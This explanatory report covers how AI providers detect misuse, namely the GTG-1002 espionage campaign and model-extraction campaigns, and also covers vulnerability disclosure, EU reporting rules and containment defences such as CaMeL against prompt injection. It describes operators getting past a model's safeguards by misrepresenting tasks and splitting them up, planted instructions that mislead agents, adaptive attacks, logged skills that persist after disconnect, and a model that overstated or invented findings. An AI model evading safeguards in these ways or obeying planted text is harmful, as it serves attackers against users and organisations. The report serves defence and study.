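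Attacks are also getting cheaper, which makes smaller targets worth attacking. AI systems can now find some flaws at little cost, and attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign got past a commercial AI system's safeguards and had it do much of their work.

Agents' growing permissions may do the most to increase the harm. Trout and colleagues say that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the length of tasks they can do alone doubles about every four months. As agents become more capable, owners have more reason to give them access to money and company systems. Better training may reduce the share of attacks that succeed. If that share fell from 4% to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall by seven-eighths, provided the average damage per compromised agent stayed the same. An eightfold rise in that damage would cancel the improvement.

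## How exploitation is detected

The longer an attack goes unnoticed, the more harm it can do. Detecting an attack depends partly on which records the defender has, because a request that looks harmless by itself may be one of thousands used to copy a model or break into a company.

### Four levels of observation

A model provider can examine a single request, one account's activity over time, or patterns across all its accounts. It normally can't see what the same people do with another company's models.

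| What someone examines | Who has the records | What the records can reveal | What they tend to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One request | The model provider and the company running the product | A known attack or a plainly forbidden task | Harm that depends on context |
| One account over time | The provider and the account's owner | A jump in volume, or steps that add up to an attack | Work divided among accounts |
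| Many accounts | The provider, and sometimes a cloud company | Shared payment details, timing or wording | Activity on other providers' models |
| Several providers | Nobody has them all, but companies and governments can pool some | An operation that uses several models | Models that people run themselves |

Providers usually check single requests with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A classifier can act before the model replies, so it can prevent harm as well as detect it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. Many requests are harder to judge, because a security consultant and an intruder might both ask for help testing a server. Anthropic sends some of this security work through a programme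 that verifies legitimate defenders.

Some harm isn't visible in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 personas to send about 2.36 million messages and hold conversations with at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, with no sign that the other person was paying for the conversation and believed they were talking to a human.

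An account's history gives more context, and its owner may be the first to notice a problem. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. A spending alert should catch a jump like that early if the company has set one and somebody responds. Smaller thefts are harder to spot, and another group of attackers tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

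Comparing accounts can reveal that apparently unrelated customers are working together, and comparing evidence across providers can reveal more. The dating studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures, so each provider had only part of the evidence until Anthropic shared its findings. Providers are limited in what they can share, though, because they compete with one another and their records contain customers' private data.

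### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious requests are so rare that even a very accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier flags 99% of the malicious requests (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The classifier would then flag 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

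The classifier flags 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take more than 8,000 hours. Blocking every flagged request would avoid that work but would also block about 100,000 harmless ones.

Grouping requests by account helps enormously. Suppose the same 100 million requests come from two million accounts that make 50 each, and two of the accounts are entirely malicious. The provider investigates an account only if it gets at least three flags. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless account gets that many is

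1 − [0.999⁵⁰ + 50(0.001)(0.999⁴⁹) + 1,225(0.001²)(0.999⁴⁸)] ≈ 0.0019%

The three terms in the brackets are the chances of zero, one and two flags. Among two million accounts, about 38 harmless ones reach the threshold, and so do the two malicious ones. A reviewer now has about 40 accounts to check, and about one in 20 is malicious.

But errors usually aren't independent. A computer security teacher might ask 50 harmless questions that all look alarming. In an extreme case, the 100,000 false alarms could all come from 2,000 accounts like that, and the provider would have 2,000 harmless accounts to investigate instead of 38. Missed attacks can cluster too. If an attacker's wording is unlike the classifier's training data, the classifier may miss all 50 of their requests despite its 99% average.

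Attackers can also make grouping less useful by using more accounts. The table keeps the total at 100 malicious requests and assumes each account's other requests are harmless.

| Malicious requests per account | Accounts involved | Average number with at least three flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 |

Detection drops sharply once an account makes fewer malicious requests than the threshold. The provider could investigate after a single flag, which would catch about 99 of the 100 accounts in the last row, but it would also have to investigate about 98,000 harmless accounts.

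A better response is to look for links between the accounts. If the provider discovers that the same card paid for all 100, it can count their flags together. The group would have about 104 flags, compared with about five for 100 harmless accounts. A second detector can also help if it makes different mistakes, but detectors that look for different things are hard to combine, as with the scanners on ClawHub.

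### Templates, decoys and tool logs

The simplest detectors compare text with known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web this way because running a learned detector on more than a billion pages would have taken too much computing power. Their algorithm checks each page for every phrase on their list in a single pass. This kind of matching works well on text that people copy, and nearly all the planted prompts the researchers confirmed follow one of 54 templates.

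Their results also show the base-rate problem in real data. The search flagged 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, and the researchers confirmed planted prompts on 9,676 of them. It produced only about nine false alarms per million addresses searched, a rate more than 100 times lower than the classifier's in the example. Still, more than half of the flagged pages were harmless, because planted prompts are about as rare as false alarms. The search's sensitivity is unknown, since the researchers didn't check pages without a match.

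Decoys cause few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them. A company might store a fake password among its real ones and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the company's email agent tries the password, something has probably misled the agent. The alarm doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, so it can catch new attacks.

A decoy works only if the attacker finds it and uses it. If a company stores 100 keys, two of them fake, an intruder who tries five at random has about a 10% chance of hitting a decoy. With ten fakes among the 100, the chance rises to about 42%. Website owners use a similar trick when they plant requests on their sites to identify AI visitors, but it would miss most of them if models obeyed as rarely as they did in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

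Tool logs record an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) describes running suspicious OpenClaw skills in an isolated environment and collecting 261,891 lines of logs. In one session, an agent scheduled ten background jobs within 29 seconds, each set to run every minute. In another, an agent kept trying to install more skills after the user had disconnected. An ordinary program can flag either pattern without interpreting the skill's instructions.

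Nearly all the confirmed attacks involved tools that write files, run commands or start other processes. Tools that only read data accounted for almost none, although the agent used them often. A company with little time for monitoring could therefore monitor the more powerful tools first. But Hossain and colleagues ran only skills that both their own analysis and a marketplace scanner had flagged, so their results are weak evidence about skills that nobody suspected. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much older than current models and may be easier to mislead.

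Whoever runs the agent usually has the fullest logs, though many people who run OpenClaw at home have probably never opened theirs. The model provider can see the tool calls its model made and what the wrapper sent back, but not everything that happened on the user's computer.

### Finding patterns in private conversations

Providers also want to find kinds of misuse that they haven't thought to look for, but having staff read conversations would be slow and intrusive. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying usage while exposing less private data. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations, and Clio leaves out groups below a minimum size.

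Grouping similar requests across accounts can reveal coordination that checking each request separately would miss. For example, hundreds of accounts asking for nearly identical product reviews would form a noticeable group even if every request was permissible. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare activity. If only two of two million accounts were malicious, they might never appear in any group that an analyst could see.

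Newer tools have a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions classifiers for attempts to copy a model, "behavioral fingerprinting" of traffic, and tools for finding coordinated accounts. Unlike Clio, whose summaries can stay anonymous, these tools have to identify particular accounts so that the company can ban them. Anthropic gives no error rates for them, so outsiders can't tell how many attackers they miss or how many honest customers they flag.

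### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that intruders were using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

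The operators chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from searching for flaws to exploiting them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. The operators got past its safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work and dividing it into tasks that each looked legitimate.

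Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, far too fast for a person to direct each one. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group operated unnoticed.

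Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with other cases by scoring 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account could receive up to 35 points for the threat posed by its user, 35 for the help the model could provide and 30 for the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30, and the median account used 16.

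Counting the techniques used would therefore not have singled out GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues think the campaign's distinguishing feature was the software that let Claude carry out a long series of steps with little human involvement, and Anthropic is developing detectors for that kind of behaviour. But the scores were assigned after the investigations and include investigators' judgements of impact, so they don't show that scoring would have caught the campaign sooner. Anthropic had also already caught all 832 accounts, and accounts it missed may look different.

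Outsiders could verify very little of the original account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own logs. It could see only the group's use of Claude, not any use of other models. The company has a commercial interest in the story because it presents Claude as a tool for defenders. But it also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which makes the campaign sound less formidable.

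### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by distillation without its owner's permission. A single question and answer from an extraction campaign may be ordinary, so the evidence is mostly in the pattern across many exchanges.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

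Several clues connected the accounts. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

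Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns. The periods in the table vary, so the daily averages give a better comparison than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | more than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
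| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. The requests contained the same fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to connect the accounts to a single operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In June, Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) had reported a much lower count. The increase probably includes later traffic and may also include earlier traffic that Anthropic hadn't yet traced.

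After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies often use the same resellers. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so it can act against all its accounts together. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* that stopping the problem completely is very hard but slowing it down is worthwhile.

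Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts without its logs, but the extraction claims have more outside support than the GTG-1002 account. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported extraction attempts in February, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted, which no single provider could have worked out from its own traffic.

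The agencies may have relied heavily on the providers' own evidence, in which case their advisory isn't fully independent. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it used its February report to argue for US controls on chip exports. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly yet, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't answer CNBC's later requests for comment. Their silence leaves little public evidence against the allegations, though it doesn't confirm them. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large-scale extraction took place, but the exact totals and the attribution of each account depend mostly on Anthropic's own claims.

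Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A 90% reduction in Alibaba's traffic would still leave about 15 million exchanges over three months, close to the February total for three companies. The estimated reduction may also be too high, because a company can't count extraction that it doesn't detect. The measured amount could fall just because attackers have become better at hiding their traffic.

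OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a more controlled test. Automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training a copy. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test didn't cover copying from ordinary answers. OpenAI still takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

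Financial records also indicate how much unauthorised use continues until the provider stops it. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.66–2.33 billion, may have come from users who broke its access rules. This includes revenue from unauthorised resale and from use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so much of it may be unrelated to extraction. Anthropic says finding and blocking these accounts takes time, and it continues to receive payments until then. Providers therefore lose revenue when they detect such users sooner, although Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September.

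### What monitoring can't see

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, they may be the only person who can see how it is used. The developer receives no requests and can't ban anyone. Defenders have to wait until something reaches the outside world, such as a planted email or an attempt to break into a server. Extraction could widen this blind spot if companies release copied models for anyone to download. OpenAI points out that a copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

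Silent corruption, such as the wrong answers caused by the cache faults GRIEF found, is hard to detect even with complete logs. A company could check for it by regularly asking the model questions with known answers. If a fault corrupted one answer in 10,000, the company would need to ask about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so a single wrong answer wouldn't reveal the cause. If the fault occurs only while an attacker is sending requests, tests at other times will miss it.

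Testers can rarely find a delayed backdoor by guessing its trigger. If the trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences. A planted memory can also cause harm long after the attack. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and the memory causes a theft on day 60, the logs will show the theft but not the message that planted the memory.

Privacy protections limit detection too. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies. A classifier can still check requests as they arrive, but investigators can't go back through an account's history. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions had used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned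 within days.

Keeping more data would help investigators, but it would also expose more people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In that traffic, Anthropic's investigators found internal company code and working passwords from people who did not know they were using Claude.

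## Disclosure, repair and containment

A provider that learns of a flaw in its AI product can repair the flaw, limit the damage, or both. Repair is less certain than with ordinary software, because a model may have no faulty code to correct. To contain a flaw, the provider assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and restricts what they can then do.

### From report to repair

Engineers first have to reproduce the flaw. If an attack on a model works 10% of the time, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. After the repair, they need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate has fallen below 1%, and that result covers only the inputs they tried.

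The provider can change the model or something around it. Providers rarely publish how long each kind of repair takes, so the speeds in the table are rough comparisons.

| Repair | Speed | What it may break | Whether copies in use receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software patch | Hours to weeks | Features that relied on the old code | Hosted copies do; installed copies need an update |
| Retraining | Often weeks or more | Unrelated abilities, or willingness to do harmless tasks | Hosted copies do; downloaded weights stay as they were |
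| Filter | Hours to days | Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Only traffic that passes through the filter |
| Product change | Days to months | The feature that gave the attacker a route | Hosted copies do; installed copies need an update |
| Fewer permissions | Minutes | Tasks that need the permission | Only deployments whose settings change |
| Withdrawal | Minutes for a hosted model | Everything that depends on the model | Downloaded copies keep running |

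Developers can retrain a model without starting from scratch. Rescorla puts the cost of training a new model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and describes later adjustments as relatively inexpensive. But an improvement on one test may not carry over to another. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 that its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and 9.0% on their own, harder set. The new version doesn't protect anyone still running the original Llama.

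Adding a filter doesn't change the model, but it can stop an agent from doing its work. In the same study, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of its tasks with no defence and none with the ProtectAI filter, which couldn't tell attacks from helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in. Another filter, PromptGuard2, didn't interfere with ordinary work, but it only reduced the success rate of attacks from 38% to 27%. When it detected an attack, it discarded everything the tool had returned, including information the agent needed, and the agent then completed only 21% of its tasks. An attacker could therefore set off the filter deliberately to stop an agent from working.

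A provider can close an attack route for every user of a hosted service at once by changing the product, as OpenAI apparently did with ZombieAgent after 81 days. But *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that text already planted in an agent's memory can keep influencing it. The provider or owner therefore also has to find and delete that text.

### Who needs to know

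Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it before making it public. A bug in one company's software usually needs to be reported only to that company. But an attack that transfers between AI models may work on models from five companies. If the finder tells only one of them, the eventual announcement could show attackers how to target the other four.

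Telling everyone also has drawbacks. If each of five providers independently has an 80% chance of finishing its repair within 90 days, the chance that all five finish is only 33%. If any provider misses the deadline, the finder must either publish while some products are still vulnerable or leave the other providers' customers uninformed for longer. Each extra recipient might also leak the details. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20.

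Publishing a weakness warns users, who can disconnect an email account or turn off a feature, and lets other researchers check whether the repair works. It also tells attackers where to look, so whether it does more good than harm depends on who can still be attacked. Once a provider has fixed a hosted product, the details are mostly useful against other products with the same weakness. Nobody has a complete list of the people running an open-weight model, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them, but the attack will keep working on every copy they don't replace. Whoever finds the weakness can reduce the risk by naming the affected products and describing the precautions without releasing a working exploit.

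*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules and use a standard report form, so that companies could reproduce and rank reports more easily. Providers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects. This addresses flaws that transfer between systems, because a finder can't be expected to know which companies' products share a weakness.

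### What companies accept

Many companies were far from this standard in 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers recognised them most often, while many application developers had only generic policies. This is a problem when the flaw is in how an application uses a model, because the model's provider may be unable to fix it.

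OpenAI (2026) widened its bounties in March with a public programme for safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers planted text that makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor guide to harm at scale. An attack that works 1% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though it could compromise 10,000 agents if used against a million.

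The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety test questions. Researchers had to apply between April and June, and the offer covered only the Codex desktop app. Someone who found the same weakness in another product or at another time would have had a less obvious place to report it.

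OpenAI's permission is also limited, because researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools must follow the terms of the companies that run those tools. One provider's safe harbour therefore can't fully protect research on an agent that uses several companies' services.

Public vulnerability databases don't cover all AI weaknesses equally well. A CVE entry identifies a flaw in particular products, so it suits a software bug in Langflow better than a jailbreak that works on many models to different degrees.

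### European reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to the European Commission. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month. These reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time.

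The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including products already on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. An installed coding agent would normally be covered, but a chatbot used only through a website may not be. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the duty also applies to open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they are involved in development. The rest of the Act's product rules take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

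The law firm Freshfields says a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence of malicious use. A demonstration by researchers, such as ZombieAgent, wouldn't be enough by itself. But once there is such evidence, a manufacturer must report the vulnerability even if it has ended support for the product. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that a customer complaint or a media report can start the time limit for reporting.

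The resulting collection of reports will help authorities warn one another, but it will also detail serious flaws that manufacturers haven't fixed. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the collection would be an extraordinary target for attackers. National authorities may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

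The EU's AI Act ties reporting to harm rather than exploitation. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The quoted clause sets no deadline in hours. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

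Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, who will report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of a list of harms (quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance, 2025). A flaw that nobody has exploited would therefore probably not qualify.

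Neither law appears to require a provider to warn its competitors about an attack that may transfer to their models. The authorities could pass on a warning, but only after an exploited flaw or a serious incident has triggered a report. For flaws that researchers find first, disclosure across providers still depends mostly on goodwill. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026.

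### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage. The simplest way to limit it is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. OpenClaw agents can reach the files, command line and browser of the computer they run on, so their owners would have to remove a lot of access to follow this principle.

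Isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely in tests, but it can't stop an attacker from misusing an account that the agent needs for its work. For example, if a sandboxed assistant can read a mailbox and send messages, an attacker may still be able to get the mailbox's contents.

Progent checks every tool call an AI agent makes against a written policy, which might allow payments only to existing contacts. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary software does the checking, so persuading the model doesn't change the rule. However, a language model can write the policy, and a badly chosen policy may allow the attack or block the user's task.

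### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from their landlord and send the summary to their flatmate. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has a second model summarise it, and sends the summary to the flatmate. The second model reads the email but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, they will not be sent even if the second model tries to comply, because the program has no step for sending them.

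In CaMeL, the user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. Security specialists call this control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which of those sequences happens, but can't add a new one. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from, so a policy can stop private data from going to an unauthorised recipient.

The guarantee does not prevent all harm. The landlord's email could still make the summary false. If the user had asked the assistant to pay the rent once the landlord confirmed the amount, a forged confirmation could trigger the payment, because the payment was already in the plan. Agent data injection, which misleads an agent with false facts, works in much the same way.

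The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that text one protected agent treats as data can reach another as an instruction. Their successor system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. Its software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the second agent's planning model never receives the attacker's words.

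Across five models, each tested with 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no added defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose undefended rates were 36.1% and 24.6%. Claude Fable 5's undefended rate was 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence. The set of attacks was fixed, so a zero rate doesn't show that any of the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

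### The cost in useful work

Containment can prevent an agent from doing what its owner wants. Estimates of CaMeL's cost vary enormously.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its developers' AgentDojo test, under attack | None within their threat model | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw*'s AgentDojo test | 0% | 29.9% with no attack | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
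| AgentDyn, with GPT-4o | 0% | 0% with no attack | 53.3% with no defence |

The first row comes from Narisetty and colleagues, who also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The second comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence and had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison. Its own defence let 0.6% of attacks through. The studies used different setups, so the gap between the first two rows may have little to do with CaMeL's design.

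CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn does reflect its design. CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, but every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. For example, an agent asked to buy something may not know until checkout that it needs a code from the user's email. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

More flexible defences did better on AgentDyn but still failed most tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks and allowed 1.7% of the attacks. DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks later changes to it, completed 30% and allowed 0.8%. The attack rates are low partly because an agent that stops early can't carry out many harmful instructions. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also helped to develop DRIFT. AgentDyn has only 60 ordinary tasks, so small differences between defences mean little.

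CaMeL may reduce task completion less when the models are stronger. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. The researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. A company would need to do the same for its own tools.

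Human approval seems to avoid the trade-off, since an agent could ask about unusual actions instead of refusing them, but there is little evidence about how well it works. Li and colleagues told their agents not to ask for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to wait for it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a version of its defence that allows approval, but with a simulated human. A real person may have too little information to judge a request, as the tests of coding agents and browsers showed, or may get used to saying yes. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, its user will see a malicious one about every 250 days. Approval is more likely to work if the agent asks rarely and states exactly what it will do, such as how much money it will send and to whom.

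### Can prompt injection be solved?

In a statement quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Whether that is right depends on whether "solved" means that attackers can never fool the model or that the system keeps the harm small when they do.

The evidence for pessimism about models is strong. Narisetty and colleagues cite Zverev and others, who found that current models don't reliably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training fixes this. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

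Newer models are harder to fool, but attackers who keep trying still often succeed. In tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure rate that climbs towards certainty, but it climbs more slowly than that suggests. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Some targets evidently resisted many attempts, though a 63% success rate would still be enough for most attackers.

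A future model could still have a reliable boundary, but nobody has demonstrated one, so it would be unwise to plan on it.

A system can be safer than the model it uses. CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on the second model resisting attacks, which is an advantage over training and filters, but it does depend on correct software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and offers an alternative with a formally verified interpreter, meaning that its developers mathematically proved certain properties of the program that enforces the rules. They tested it only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and had to relax the protection for some kinds of task.

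Defences of this kind have also had little testing against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, using a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack and say a stronger one remains untested.

Even perfect enforcement protects only as well as the policy it enforces. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that these guarantees assume somebody has specified what the agent may do. If the policy lets an assistant email anyone, the software will allow an email to the attacker. The labels can also be wrong. Most designs label whatever the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system trusts it as if the user had written it.

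People may also disagree about whether an attack did any harm. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a successor to CaMeL that blocked every AgentDojo attack except one. In that case, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the reviews to the user, which counted as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name. The developers reply that passing on public reviews broke no rule. They have a point, but a user who believed the fake review might choose the attacker's hotel next time.

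The hardest cases are when the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. A person who tells an assistant to do whatever the plumber's email asks has authorised requests they haven't read. They would probably accept a request to book an appointment and reject one to send a year's rent, but both arrive in the same email. The agent can't decide which to follow by separating instructions from data, because the user has asked it to treat the data as instructions.

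For narrow, predictable tasks, developers can already build systems in which a fooled model can do little damage, though these systems are somewhat more expensive and less convenient. Nobody has yet shown the same for an agent that has broad permissions and must change its plans as it works. An owner who wants that kind of agent has to accept more risk or personally approve more of its actions.
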